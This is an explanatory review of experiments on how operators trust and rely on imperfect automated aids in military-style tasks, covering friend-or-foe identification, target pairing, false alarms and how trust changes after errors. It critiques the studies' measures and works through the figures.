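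Participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability, but telling them the true figure led to appropriate trust and reliance. This is one of the more useful results in the field because the figure is easy to disclose and the researchers judged reliance against a calculated standard instead of counting how often participants agreed with the aid.

The correlations are harder to interpret. People who believed the aid was more reliable trusted it more, and people who trusted it more relied on it more, but belief and reliance were not strongly correlated. Bryant takes this to mean that trust is an intermediary between the two. He may be right, but when two variables are each moderately correlated with a third, their correlation with each other is usually weak. If belief affected reliance only through trust, and each of those correlations were 0.5, the correlation between belief and reliance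 would be 0.25. Participants may also have valued the outcomes differently from the official payoffs. Someone who hates the idea of shooting a friend will hold fire even when they believe that silence means an enemy.

In a follow-up experiment, changing how the operator activated the aid and the form of its feedback affected people's trust but generally not their reliance. A third experiment compared ways of displaying the reliability figure. Sensitivity was better with a symbol that faded as reliability dropped, and people relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined the figure with the identification than when it showed them separately. Jamieson later worked on aids that detect targets themselves instead of waiting for a reply. Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* reports that this kind of aid also helped soldiers more when they knew how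 far to trust it.

Disclosing an aid's reliability helps only if the operator is given the right figure. In the original example, an aid whose silence counts as "hostile" is correct for 90 contacts out of 100, because it correctly identifies all 50 enemies and 40 of the 50 friends. A soldier who hears "90 percent reliable" may apply that figure to silence, but only 83 percent of silent contacts are enemies. If hitting a friend is six times as bad as hitting an enemy is good, the soldier should fire only when the chance that the contact is an enemy is above 86 percent, so relying on the 90 percent figure will lead them to fire when they should not. The 83 percent figure also becomes wrong when the unit moves somewhere with more friends or civilians. The share of friends who fail to reply is safer to disclose because it doesn't depend on the mix of contacts, but the operator then has to work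 out how likely a silent contact is to be an enemy. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of disclosure in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, by changing the false-alarm rate of an aid that detects underwater mines and informing users of that rate.

Warning operators about a fault also doesn't always help. In their second experiment, Bryant and Smith gave 24 volunteers the handheld map of friendly positions and made it lag by ten seconds. Shots at friends rose sharply, while hits on enemies stayed above 90 percent. Every volunteer did one block of trials without knowing about the lag, then another after being told about it. They shot at friends about as often in both blocks, though habit from the first may have played a part. But a lag is also harder to correct for than an unreliable silence. A soldier who knows that one silence in six is a friend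 can be more careful about silence in general, whereas a soldier who knows that the map is ten seconds old has to work out where each friend has walked since, while deciding whether to shoot.

### Misuse and disuse with the same slides

Mary Dzindolet and colleagues ran a series of experiments in which students looked for soldiers in pictures. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes one set-up that produced misuse and another that produced disuse. In the misuse experiment, students viewed about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, each for about three quarters of a second. About half the slides contained a soldier in some degree of camouflage. After each slide, a "contrast detector" indicated "present" or "absent", and the student then decided. The detector was right about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time, depending on the group. Students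 knew their detector's accuracy and that both kinds of error were equally serious. The threshold was therefore 0.5, meaning they should have picked whichever answer was more likely.

Using signal detection theory, the researchers estimated that students erred with a probability of 0.27 when the detector was wrong and 0.13 when it was right. Students were more likely to err when the detector was wrong at all three levels of reliability. The researchers concluded that students were more likely to misuse the aid than to disuse it, and that its reliability made little difference to this.

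If students really are insensitive to the aid's reliability, that is worrying, because they should give a 60 percent aid much less weight than a 90 percent one. But the difference between 0.27 and 0.13 is poor evidence of misuse. A student who scored 80 percent alone, and sensibly copied a 90 percent aid on every slide, would be wrong every time the aid was wrong and never when it was right. This measure would count that as extreme misuse, even though the student made half as many errors as when working alone. As with agreement scores, slides that are hard for both the student and the aid would also raise the first figure, even if the student did not rely on the aid.

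The rates also don't show how often the aid is right or wrong. Suppose a student with the 90 percent aid ordinarily had an error rate of 0.27 when the aid was wrong and 0.13 when it was right. Over 200 slides, the student would make about 5 errors on the 20 slides where the aid was wrong and 23 on the other 180, so most of the errors would come from not following good advice.

In the disuse experiments, students instead answered each slide and rated their confidence before they saw the detector's answer. At the end, some of them learned how many errors they and the detector had made. The students then chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the detector's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials. Among those who had learned that the detector did far better than they had, 81 percent chose their own answers. In a similar experiment by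 Moes and colleagues in 1999, 67 percent of students ignored an aid even after they learned that it had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials.

Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the reversal to timing. They argue that people are tempted to skip their own thinking when advice comes before the decision, but not when it comes afterwards. This is plausible, but the two set-ups also asked people to do different things. The first measured answers to individual slides, while the second asked for a single choice about whose work should earn the reward. People may treat those as very different questions.

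### When is it irrational to ignore a better aid?

Choosing oneself over an aid with half the errors is a mistake if only the coupons matter, but it loses little money. A student who is right 80 percent of the time can expect $4.00 from ten trials, compared with $4.50 from an aid that is right 90 percent of the time. Some students evidently valued something else more than the extra 50 cents. In one experiment, about 17 percent of those with an automated aid mentioned a moral obligation to rely on themselves, and one wrote that being paid for their own performance "seems more 'fair' to me". In a version where the aid and the student had made about the same number of errors, 71 percent of students justified their choice with the sound reason that they would earn no more by switching.

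Nearly a quarter of participants in one of the experiments said they trusted the aid less than themselves. This is much harder to defend for anyone who had just seen the error counts. The students weren't suspicious of machines in general either. Before starting, those who were going to work with the detector expected it to make about 14 errors in 200 trials, while those who were going to work with another person's answers expected 46. Dzindolet and colleagues argue that people compare the aid with themselves and overrate their own ability. In a later study, feedback showing that the aid performed better, given after each trial or at the end, reduced disuse.

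The stakes in a command post are higher than cafeteria coupons, and there are at least two good reasons to overrule an aid that makes half as many errors as the operator. One is that the aid's errors may be worse. Suppose that in 200 decisions an operator shoots at 2 friends and misses 18 enemies, while following the aid would mean shooting at 10 friends and missing no enemies. The aid makes 10 errors and the operator makes 20. But if shooting at a friend is ten times as bad as missing an enemy (C = 10V), the operator's errors total 38V and the aid's total 100V.

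Operators also often know which of their own answers are unreliable. An operator might be right 95 percent of the time on easy contacts and 65 percent on hard ones, with equal numbers of each, while an aid is right 90 percent of the time on both. The operator alone averages 80 percent. Following the aid on everything gives 90 percent, but following it only on the hard contacts gives 92.5 percent. This operator should overrule the aid fairly often but not ignore it. The students did not have this option, because they had to use either all of their own answers or all of the detector's. Their choice shows that many people will turn down a better aid when they must follow it on everything or not at all, but it is weaker evidence about operators who can decide one contact at a time.

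## What happens to performance when the aid is wrong?

Operators usually decide faster or more accurately with an aid than without one, as long as its advice is correct. When the advice is wrong, how much performance suffers depends heavily on the kind of advice. Much of the evidence for this comes from one small experiment, reported in *Effects of imperfect automation on decision making in a simulated command and control task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007).

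### The sensor-to-shooter task

The 18 participants did the map task mentioned earlier, pairing the most dangerous enemy unit with a friendly unit to engage it. The task simulates the decision between detecting a target and firing at it, a chain the military calls "sensor to shooter". Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues used the task again in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (2012), which gives its rules. Their map had three enemy units and six artillery units, making 18 possible pairings. Only artillery could engage enemies, and only within 20 kilometres. The closest artillery unit had priority, and distance to the headquarters settled ties. Participants had ten seconds for each decision.

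Every problem in this task has a correct answer that anyone could find with a ruler and enough time. The aid saves effort but provides nothing that the operator couldn't work out.

Rovira and colleagues compared the information aid (the plain list of pairings) with the three decision aids (the ranked list, the best three and the single best). They scripted the errors so that each aid was correct in 80 percent of cases in one condition and 60 percent in the other.

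*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, by Parasuraman and two Army researchers, summarises the results. Correct advice improved accuracy, and decision aids helped more than the information aid. The benefit was smallest with the ranked list, larger with the best three pairings, and largest with the single best pairing. Correct advice from the decision aids also made decisions significantly faster.

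The ranking of the aids reversed when they were wrong. In the 80 percent condition, accuracy fell sharply when any of the three decision aids was wrong, but not when the information aid was. In the 60 percent condition, errors by either kind of aid reduced accuracy, and the difference between the two kinds was smaller.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo attribute the difference to who evaluates the options. Operators with the plain list keep working with the raw data, while those with a decision aid may stop looking for alternatives. The full ranked list also did harm, even though it removed none of the options, so putting a wrong pairing at the top seems to have been enough to mislead people.

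They also describe how a more reliable aid can produce more over-reliance, because operators get fewer reminders to check an aid that is wrong once in five cases than one that is wrong twice in five. This explains why wrong decision advice did relatively less harm in the 60 percent condition, but not why the information aid's errors began to harm performance there. Perhaps operators had too little accurate data left to reason from, but 18 people are too few to rule out chance.

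### From single errors to overall accuracy

A large loss of accuracy on wrong advice does not necessarily make an aid harmful, because wrong advice may be rare. If r is the aid's reliability, then

overall accuracy = r × (accuracy when the aid is right) + (1 − r) × (accuracy when it is wrong)

Suppose an operator is right 85 percent of the time without help. With an 80 percent reliable aid, the operator is right in 95 percent of the cases where the aid is right and 50 percent of those where it is wrong. Overall accuracy with the aid is then 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50 = 86 percent, only one point better than working alone, because the 35-point loss in the one case out of five where the aid is wrong nearly cancels the ten-point gain in the other four.

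An information aid might help less when right and hurt less when wrong. The following figures, also invented, compare the two.

| Reliability | Information aid (90% when right, 80% when wrong) | Decision aid (95% when right, 50% when wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 86% | 77% |
| 0.80 | 88% | 86% |
| 0.95 | 89.5% | 92.8% |

On these numbers, the decision aid outperforms the information aid above a reliability of about 0.86. The 50 percent figure is probably too high for a highly reliable aid, since people check it less. But even if operators using the 0.95 aid were wrong every time it was, they would still score just over 90 percent, slightly above those using the information aid.

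Accuracy alone therefore doesn't justify the rule that designers should automate choices only moderately unless the aid is perfect. The rule makes more sense if the aid's errors are worse than the operator's, for example if it recommends firing on friendly troops. It also makes sense if an enemy can cut reliability from 0.95 to 0.60 once the fighting starts, because the decision aid loses far more from that drop.

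How an operator follows the aid matters as much as how often. Suppose the operator copies the aid in a share k of cases, picked without any sense of whether it is right, and works alone on the rest. If u is the operator's unaided accuracy, the total is

overall accuracy = k × r + (1 − k) × u

If the aid is right 80 percent of the time and the unaided operator is right 85 percent of the time, each decision the operator copies from the aid lowers the expected number of correct decisions. An aid that is less accurate than its operator can help only if the operator follows it more readily when it is right than when it is wrong.

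The 2012 experiment suggests that people can do this. Parasuraman and colleagues tested 100 young adults, half with gene variants linked to low activity of an enzyme that affects dopamine and half with variants linked to high activity. Participants did 50 trials without an aid, 50 with an aid that was always right, and then 200 with an aid that was right 80 percent of the time. The aid recommended a single pairing, and participants knew only that it was highly but not perfectly reliable.

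| Accuracy | Low-activity group | High-activity group |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 83.9% | 82.5% |
| Aid always right | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| 80% aid, when right | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| 80% aid, when wrong | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| 80% aid, all trials | 89.9% | 87.6% |

The totals fit the formula. For the high-activity group, 0.8 × 90.6 + 0.2 × 75.4 = 87.6. Both groups did better with the imperfect aid than they or the aid did alone, so they can't have been copying it blindly. They also made mistakes on about 6 percent of the trials with the perfect aid, when copying every answer would have given them a perfect score.

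Some of the improvement must come from practice, because everyone did the unaided trials first. The low-activity group scored 2.6 points higher with wrong advice than with no advice. Wrong advice can hardly have helped, so practice probably added at least 2.6 points. After adding 2.6 points to the unaided scores, the imperfect aid is still ahead by 2.5 points in one group and 3.4 in the other, but a larger practice effect would reduce those gains.

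Participants could click a button to see the distances behind a recommendation. Both groups rarely did so when the advice was correct, but when it was wrong, the low-activity group checked more than twice as often as the high-activity group. To single out the wrong recommendations, they must have already noticed something odd on the map, so checking was probably a response to suspicion rather than a routine. People who checked more also tended to report less trust (correlation −0.64). The genetic explanation is much less certain than the behaviour, and Parasuraman and colleagues call for a larger replication before anyone uses it to select operators.

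These results also bear on how good an aid has to be before it is worth having. Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, cite a review by Wickens and Dixon, who put the point at a reliability of 70 percent. Below it, an unreliable aid was worse than none. The accuracy formula gives a different break-even point for each task and operator:

break-even r = (u − accuracy when wrong) / (accuracy when right − accuracy when wrong)

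The break-even reliability, below which an aid makes performance worse, is 78 percent for the hypothetical operator with the decision aid. For the high-activity group it is 47 percent, or 64 percent after adding 2.6 points for practice. These estimates assume that people would treat a less reliable aid the same way, which they probably wouldn't. Seventy percent is a poor threshold for deciding whether to buy a particular aid, though it may be a fair average for the displays that Wickens and Dixon reviewed. An operator who does badly alone, or who can easily spot the aid's errors, can benefit from an aid that is less reliable than that.

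### Air defence, longer missions and missiles in flight

Crocoll and Coury had already found the difference between information and decision automation in an air defence task in 1990. Participants identified and engaged aircraft with an imperfect aid that gave either status information about a target or a recommendation about its identity. Wrong recommendations hurt performance more than wrong information did. The researchers kept the aid's reliability fixed, so the experiment couldn't show whether errors hurt performance more when they are rarer.

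In 2003, McGarry and colleagues had people do a battlefield engagement task for either 10 or 30 minutes. Errors by decision automation again reduced accuracy more than errors by information automation, in both the short and long tasks. In the longer task, unreliable decision automation also slowed people down more. Participants reported more stress in the longer conditions with automation, although such aids are supposed to reduce stress.

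McGarry's work is only partly independent support, because the 2003 and 2007 experiments share authors and use very similar tasks. The 2007 experiment also tested only two levels of reliability, so it can't show exactly where the pattern changes as reliability rises.

A more realistic error appears in work on the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile the US Navy was designing so that operators could redirect it in flight. A single strike might involve 128 missiles. If a new target appeared, such as an air defence launcher that had just begun transmitting, an operator would have to choose which missile to divert. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested whether a computer should recommend one.

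The participants were 64 engineering students, each with about 90 minutes of training. They worked from a printed grid of missiles and targets that showed which missiles could reach the new target and how much time remained to decide. Each student completed one scenario with the grid alone and another with circles beside the candidate missiles, shaded from white for a poor match to black for the best. For half the students, the aided scenario included intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account and that made its top choice wrong.

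Students decided significantly faster with the circles, but not significantly more accurately. Students given a wrong recommendation gave more wrong answers than those given a correct one (p = .024). They were no slower, so there is no sign that the conflict made them hesitate. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so under the formula the gains from correct recommendations and the losses from wrong ones could cancel out.

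The p-value may be unreliable because Cummings and Guerlain used a McNemar test, which compares two answers from the same person, but different people received the right and wrong recommendations. The extra intelligence may also have made those scenarios harder, whether or not students were biased towards the circles. Each student made only one aided decision, on paper, which gives little idea of how someone would behave after watching the same aid for a month.

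The experiment is still useful because the aid failed for lack of a fact that the operator had, although its algorithm worked as designed. For example, an intelligence agency might predict another target nearby, which would make it wise to hold back the best missile. Improving the ranking would not fix this unless someone entered the fact into the system.

In response, Cummings and Guerlain planned a prototype in which the computer would find the missiles that could reach the target and had the right warhead, but would leave the ranking to the operator. This closely follows the distinction between information and decision automation. They also cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, in which pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft did better with accurate advice than without an aid, and worse with wrong advice. Sarter and Schroeder likewise recommended displays that show the situation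 over displays that tell pilots what to do, unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

### False alarms and misses

An aid that detects threats can fail by giving a false alarm or by missing a threat. Designers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. If an aid often gives false alarms but never misses a threat, operators should check each alarm and can relax between alarms. If it misses many threats but never gives a false alarm, they should act on every alarm and keep searching between alarms.

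Chen and Terrence tested both kinds for the US Army, which was considering having a tank's gunner also operate an unmanned ground vehicle. Twenty-four students searched for targets from a simulated tank while monitoring or driving the robot and answering questions over a voice link. The aid signalled an enemy's direction with a dot on the screen and a vibrating belt around the waist. Each 15-minute scenario had ten enemies and ten civilians, and the aid was meant to signal only the enemies.

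Both versions had a nominal reliability of 60 percent. The version prone to false alarms signalled all ten enemies but added eight false alerts, so only 56 percent of its alerts were real. The version prone to misses gave no false alerts but signalled only two of the ten enemies. Twelve students used each version. The averages across the three types of robot task were as follows.

| Measure | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
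|---|---|---|
| Enemies found by the gunner | 66% | 55% |
| Civilians found by the gunner | 36% | 49% |
| Targets found with the robot | 77% | 76% |
| Voice questions answered correctly | 78% | 83% |

With the aid that signalled every enemy, students still found only about two thirds of them. In an earlier experiment with perfectly reliable signals, gunners had found more than 80 percent. The false alarms apparently taught at least some students to ignore real ones, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. The other aid signalled only two enemies, but students found more than five on average, so they must have been searching for themselves. They also found more civilians, which Chen and Terrence take as a sign that the students looked more at the gunner's screen.

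The averages don't show that all this looking hurt the operator's other tasks, although earlier work had suggested it would. Students found almost the same share of targets with the robot whichever aid they had, and answered slightly more questions with the aid prone to misses. Results elsewhere conflict too. Dixon and Wickens found in 2006 that false alarms affect how people respond to alarms and misses affect how they respond to silence, with little overlap. A year later, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found that false alarms affected both responses, perhaps because they reduced trust in the whole system.

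Chen and Terrence suggest that which kind of error does more harm depends on the person. Students who rated themselves good at controlling their attention did better with an aid prone to misses than with one prone to false alarms, apparently because they ignored many of the false alarms but didn't rely on the miss-prone aid's silence. Students who rated themselves poor at this did better with the aid prone to false alarms, because they responded to its alerts but relied too much on the other aid's silence. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the aid.

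This is a reasonable hypothesis, but splitting 24 people by aid and by attention leaves about six in each group. Among the 12 students with the aid prone to misses, Chen and Terrence found no significant difference between those with good and poor attention. The experiment also had no group without an aid, so it can't show whether either version was worse than having no aid.

The 60 percent figure is a larger problem. It includes credit for ten correct silences by an aid that found only a fifth of the enemies. The number of correct silences depends on how the experimenter divides up the time when nothing happens, so the same device could easily have scored higher or lower. A gunner would want to know the share of enemies an aid finds and the share of its alerts that are real. One of these aids found every enemy and 56 percent of its alerts were real, while the other found 20 percent of the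 enemies and all of its alerts were real.

Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller*, found that controllers performed marginally worse with an aid that missed conflicts between aircraft than with one that gave false alarms, the opposite of the "cry wolf" results. The controllers also felt more confident about working without the aid when it was imperfect, but their trust ratings did not differ. An operator may therefore rely less on an aid because of a change in self-confidence that a trust questionnaire would not detect.

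### Experiments from 2025

Newer simulations look much more like current weapons, but their errors still tend to be scripted. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) put 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience in an F-16 simulator. Each participant commanded four uncrewed aircraft on a mission against enemy air defences and had to tell real targets from decoys. A tablet combined the aircraft's sensor data into a confidence score, and participants were to treat a score above 80 percent as a recommendation to attack. They could also open each aircraft's data to check the score. The experimenter, not a trained model, decided which scores would be misleading.

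Participants followed more recommendations and identified more targets correctly in missions where the advice was good or began well. Their average trust was 3.82 out of 5 in those missions and 2.37 in the others. These results repeat the basic finding that wrong advice lowers accuracy. Participants also relied less on a bad aid, which is easier when most of its advice is wrong and a report after each decision reveals the truth. The experiment did not compare information automation with decision automation, so it can't confirm the main 2007 result.

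The paper's table of conditions and results section are also inconsistent about two missions. The table lists one mission as having only wrong recommendations, while the results section describes it as starting with three correct ones. The other mission has the reverse problem. The high trust in the first mission fits the results section better, but it is unclear exactly how much bad advice produced the drop in trust.

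Scielzo and Lin found that trust, measured by a questionnaire after each mission, correlated with accuracy (0.41) and with following recommendations (0.48). These figures combine missions with good and bad aids, so they don't show that trust improves performance. A good aid would raise both trust and accuracy even if neither affected the other. Participants' running trust ratings during the missions were not significantly related to performance.

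In a more abstract experiment, *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people sorted shapes into two categories with the help of automated cues. Correct cues helped with difficult shapes, although they did not make people more efficient by the researchers' measure. When the experimenters mixed cues of different reliability at random, overall reliability mattered less and the accuracy of each cue mattered more. This is relevant to a command post with several aids on one screen, where staff may lose track of which one is usually right. But sorting shapes involves no enemy, no competing tasks and no consequences for mistakes, so the result still needs to be tested with military tasks.

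Neither experiment tests what happens when a learned model makes its own mistakes. A script can place errors on easy and hard cases alike, but a learned classifier is likely to fail on particular kinds of case, and the effect on the operator depends on which kind. If the model fails on blurred images, the operator will probably struggle with them too. If a small change to the pixels fools it, the operator may see at once that the answer is absurd. Suppose operators without an aid are right on 85 percent of all cases but only 60 percent of those that the model gets wrong. If operators with the aid were also right on 60 percent of those cases, they would show no automation bias, but comparing them with the 85 percent average would suggest a loss of 25 points. Researchers who test these models will need to measure how operators perform without the aid on the same cases that the models get wrong.

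## How does trust form and change during a mission?

Wrong advice immediately makes an operator less accurate, and it also changes how much they trust the next recommendation. A questionnaire at the end of a session can't capture that change, because it may produce the same score for an operator whose trust rose steadily and for one who trusted the aid completely until it failed ten minutes ago. To see the difference, researchers have to ask for ratings throughout the task, and most who have done so used tasks very different from combat.

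### Before the first recommendation

Operators begin a mission with some trust in the aid, based on their training, what colleagues have said about it, and their general attitude to machines. This initial trust can be high. In Dzindolet's slide experiments, for example, students expected far fewer errors from an untried detector than from a human partner.

A person's general attitude toward machines seems to affect how much they trust an aid more than how they react to its good or bad advice. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, asked 75 people how readily they trust machines, then had them work with an aid for 40 trials. With aids of equal reliability, people who scored ten points higher on this initial measure ended about 4.5 points higher on a 100-point trust scale. But the initial scores made no significant difference to how far trust rose after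 good advice or fell after bad advice.

Scielzo and Lin found that the military pilots in their F-16 simulator were more inclined to trust technology than the non-pilots, scoring 3.96 versus 3.58 on a five-point scale. The pilots were also about 17 years older on average, so flying experience may not explain the difference.

The basis of early trust is less clear. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, studied people running a simulated industrial process and found that trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. They also distinguished predictability (the automation behaves as expected from moment to moment), dependability (people can count on it to do its job) and faith (it will cope with situations they haven't seen yet). They expected trust to grow in that order, but *Revisiting Trust in Machines* reports that their results suggested the reverse. Trust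 could plausibly start with faith when an aid with a good reputation arrives in a unit, since a crew that has never used it can't have observed whether it is predictable. The order isn't settled, though, and later work suggests that trust rests on dependability throughout.

### Lee and Moray's equation

The best-known model of how trust then changes comes from a study of a simulated pasteurisation plant. In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run two pumps and a heater, each of which they could set to automatic or manual control. According to Yang and colleagues, participants did 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each one. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply on those two trials.

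Lee and Moray then fitted an equation to the ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give its coefficients, which multiply out to:

trust now = 0.570 × previous trust − 0.740 × fault now + 0.296 × previous fault + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × previous performance

"Previous" refers to the trial immediately before. Performance is what the operator and the automation achieved together, as a percentage of the best possible result. Fault is the gap between what the operator set and what the pump delivered, coded as 0 for no fault and from 1 for a 15 percent error to 4 for a 35 percent error. The model has no separate terms for trials further back, because adding them didn't improve the fit. Those trials affect current trust only through their effect on previous trust.

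Suppose an operator's trust starts at 5 and performance is normally 70 percent. On trial 5, the pump develops the largest fault, and performance falls to 50 percent.

| Trial | Fault code | Performance | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70% | 6.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 70% | 7.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 70% | 7.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 70% | 7.7 |
| 5 | 4 | 50% | 3.6 |
| 6 | 0 | 70% | 6.9 |
| 7 | 0 | 70% | 7.4 |
| 8 | 0 | 70% | 7.6 |

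Without the fault, trust on trial 5 would have been 7.8. The fault itself lowered it by 3.0 points and the lost output by another 1.2, for a total drop of 4.2. The operator would therefore have lost 3.0 points of trust even after recovering the output by hand.

In the equation, trust falls quickly after a single fault but also recovers quickly, whereas researchers often say that trust is quick to lose and slow to build. One good trial restores most of the lost trust because the term for the previous fault has a plus sign. A small effect remains, which fits the finding in Lee (1992), *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, that the effects of faults spread over several trials.

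The equation shouldn't be taken too literally, because it predicts that trust would settle at 11.4 on a scale that ends at 10 if performance were perfect and there were no faults. The equation summarises how one group of people reacted to a few sizes of fault in one plant.

Lee's dissertation also modelled operators' use of the three automatic controllers. Trust, self-confidence and each operator's own bias together accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 percent of the variation in use. Muir and Moray likewise found that operators used the automation they trusted and monitored it less. These links look far stronger than the weak average correlation Patton found between rated trust and use.

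This is probably partly because Patton's figure compares one person with another, while Lee tracked the same people from trial to trial and allowed for their individual habits. An operator can use an aid less whenever their own trust drops and still use it more than a colleague who trusts it more. Self-confidence also explained part of the result in Lee's model. Repeated ratings may therefore help a commander tell when a particular operator is about to stop using an aid.

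### Why some errors cost more trust than others

Yang and colleagues tested how trust changes after each piece of advice. Participants first looked at 150 pictures, then completed 40 trials. In each trial, they saw two pictures, chose the one they remembered, received a recommendation from the aid, and chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was correct and rated their trust from 0 to 100. The aid was scripted to be right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group, and participants knew only that it was imperfect.

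| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

In Yang and colleagues' study, bad advice changed trust two to four times as much as good advice. Earlier experiments had found the same imbalance, but with aids that rarely made errors. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), for instance, the aid failed only once or twice among 20 successes, and trust fell sharply after the failures. Errors that rare might stand out simply because they are surprising. Yang and colleagues found that errors still affected trust more than successes did when an aid made up to 12 errors in 40 trials.

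The aid's overall reliability had no significant effect on the size of these steps, but it affected trust by changing how many went up and how many went down. If a correct recommendation adds about 1.6 points and a wrong one takes away about 4.3, trust holds steady with an aid that is right about 73 percent of the time. This figure is rough because it weights the rows of the table equally. In the experiment, trust after the last trial averaged 56.6 with the 70 percent aid, 73.8 with the 80 percent aid and 81.6 with the 90 percent aid. The steps can't stay the same size forever, because trust in a good aid would eventually exceed the maximum of the scale. In other work, the same group found that trust levels off as people keep using one aid.

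People's trust in the aid rose more when it was right and they had been wrong (+1.9) than when both had been right (+1.2). Yang and colleagues call this a contrast effect and count it as a bias, but it seems fairly sensible, because getting an easy case right is weak evidence of an aid's ability.

The outcome's effect on trust is more troubling. When people started with the right answer and the aid advised the wrong one, trust fell by 5.0 points if they switched but by only 3.7 if they kept their answer (p = .01). The advice was equally bad in both cases. In combat, a crew that overrules a false "hostile" label and spares a friendly unit might lose less trust in the aid than a crew that fires, and so learn less from the near miss than it should.

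There is another explanation for this gap. The researchers controlled the aid's advice but not whether people followed it. People are more likely to switch when they trust the aid, and then they have more trust to lose. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to vary the outcome independently of the person's choice, for example by randomizing whether a wrongly targeted vehicle is hit. Lee and Moray's equation is at least consistent with the first explanation, since a fault that reduces output lowers trust more than one that doesn't.

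### Explaining an error

An operator who has lost trust in a good aid may start doing its work by hand, so researchers have looked for ways to repair trust after errors. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) ran three studies with students at Cameron University, using the task of finding camouflaged soldiers. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. Students given the explanation trusted and relied on the aid more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

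An explanation can justify more trust if it helps the operator predict an aid's errors. Suppose an aid mistakes tree shadows for soldiers and makes 10 errors in 100 images, all among the 20 images with strong shadows. An operator who knows this can check those 20 and accept the other 80. Now suppose a worse aid makes 40 errors scattered across all 100 images. The same explanation about shadows would not help the operator decide which images to check. It would still increase the operator's trust by making the errors seem understandable, even though the aid would be no more reliable than it was without the explanation.

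Operators' trust in an aid and their use of it could also depend on the stated reason for a failure, such as sabotage or a hardware fault. Bisantz and Seong tested this in *Assessment of operator trust in and utilization of automated decision aids* (2000). They report "some support" for the factors in their theory of trust, but this doesn't establish that sabotage reduces trust more than a hardware fault does.

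It would be reasonable for an operator's trust to depend on what caused a fault. A faulty circuit board will probably keep failing in the same way until a technician replaces it, whereas a saboteur can choose the worst moment. In Lee and Moray's equation, a 35 percent fault lowers trust by the same amount whatever caused it.

### When the consequences arrive late

In the experiments so far, people could judge the aid almost at once. Lee and Moray's participants saw the plant's output on each trial, and Yang and colleagues' participants got feedback after every answer. An artillery staff might act on ten more recommendations before anyone confirms what the first strike hit. By then, the staff may not remember why they accepted the first recommendation, and several aids may have contributed to that recommendation.

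Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, built a naval game with some of these features. The player commanded a carrier group with five aircraft. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, an attack AI suggested how many aircraft to send against the enemy carrier, and a defence AI suggested how many to keep near the player's own. The player then had 30 seconds to decide. Both AIs had learned to play by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, so their mistakes were not scripted. Each person played six games, and the analysis covers 26 people, all video game players aged 39 or younger.

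The best scores tended to come from sending defenders late and a few at a time. The defence AI instead recommended sending them immediately and together. The attack AI recommended attacking early, but the timing of the attack affected the score much less.

After a bad game, players often changed the less important decision. Many who had attacked early switched to attacking late but kept the same defence. After a good game, they were much more likely to stay with an early attack (p = .002 for the difference in switching). Players also moved towards more defensive strategies overall after heavy losses, though not reliably after small ones.

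Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong AI, which goes somewhat further than the evidence. All the aircraft came from one pool of five, so a player who delayed the attack kept more of them available for defence. The delay may therefore have been a clumsy attempt to fix the defence rather than a judgement of the attack AI. Parakh and Feigh themselves suggest that players linked their losses to a weak defence. They collected trust ratings and players' own explanations after each game but analysed only the players' actions. The results therefore show that players corrected the wrong thing, but not which AI they blamed or how much they trusted either one afterwards.

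The final score was also a misleading guide to the quality of the AIs. Players had fully trained AIs in the medium and hard games and poorly trained ones in the easy games, where scores were higher. Players who based their trust on the final score would have tended to trust the poorly trained AIs more. A staff facing a weak enemy could make the same mistake with a real aid.

The delay lasted only minutes, which is short by military standards, and a running on-screen score gave players some idea of how they were doing. If people misdirect their corrections under those conditions, they could easily do worse when they learn the results days later.

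Scielzo and Lin's participants had much better feedback, because they learned the truth after each decision. They could rate their trust on the cockpit tablet at any time, and a prompt blinked after 45 seconds without a rating. The ratings clustered around 2 and 3.8 out of 5, with few in between.

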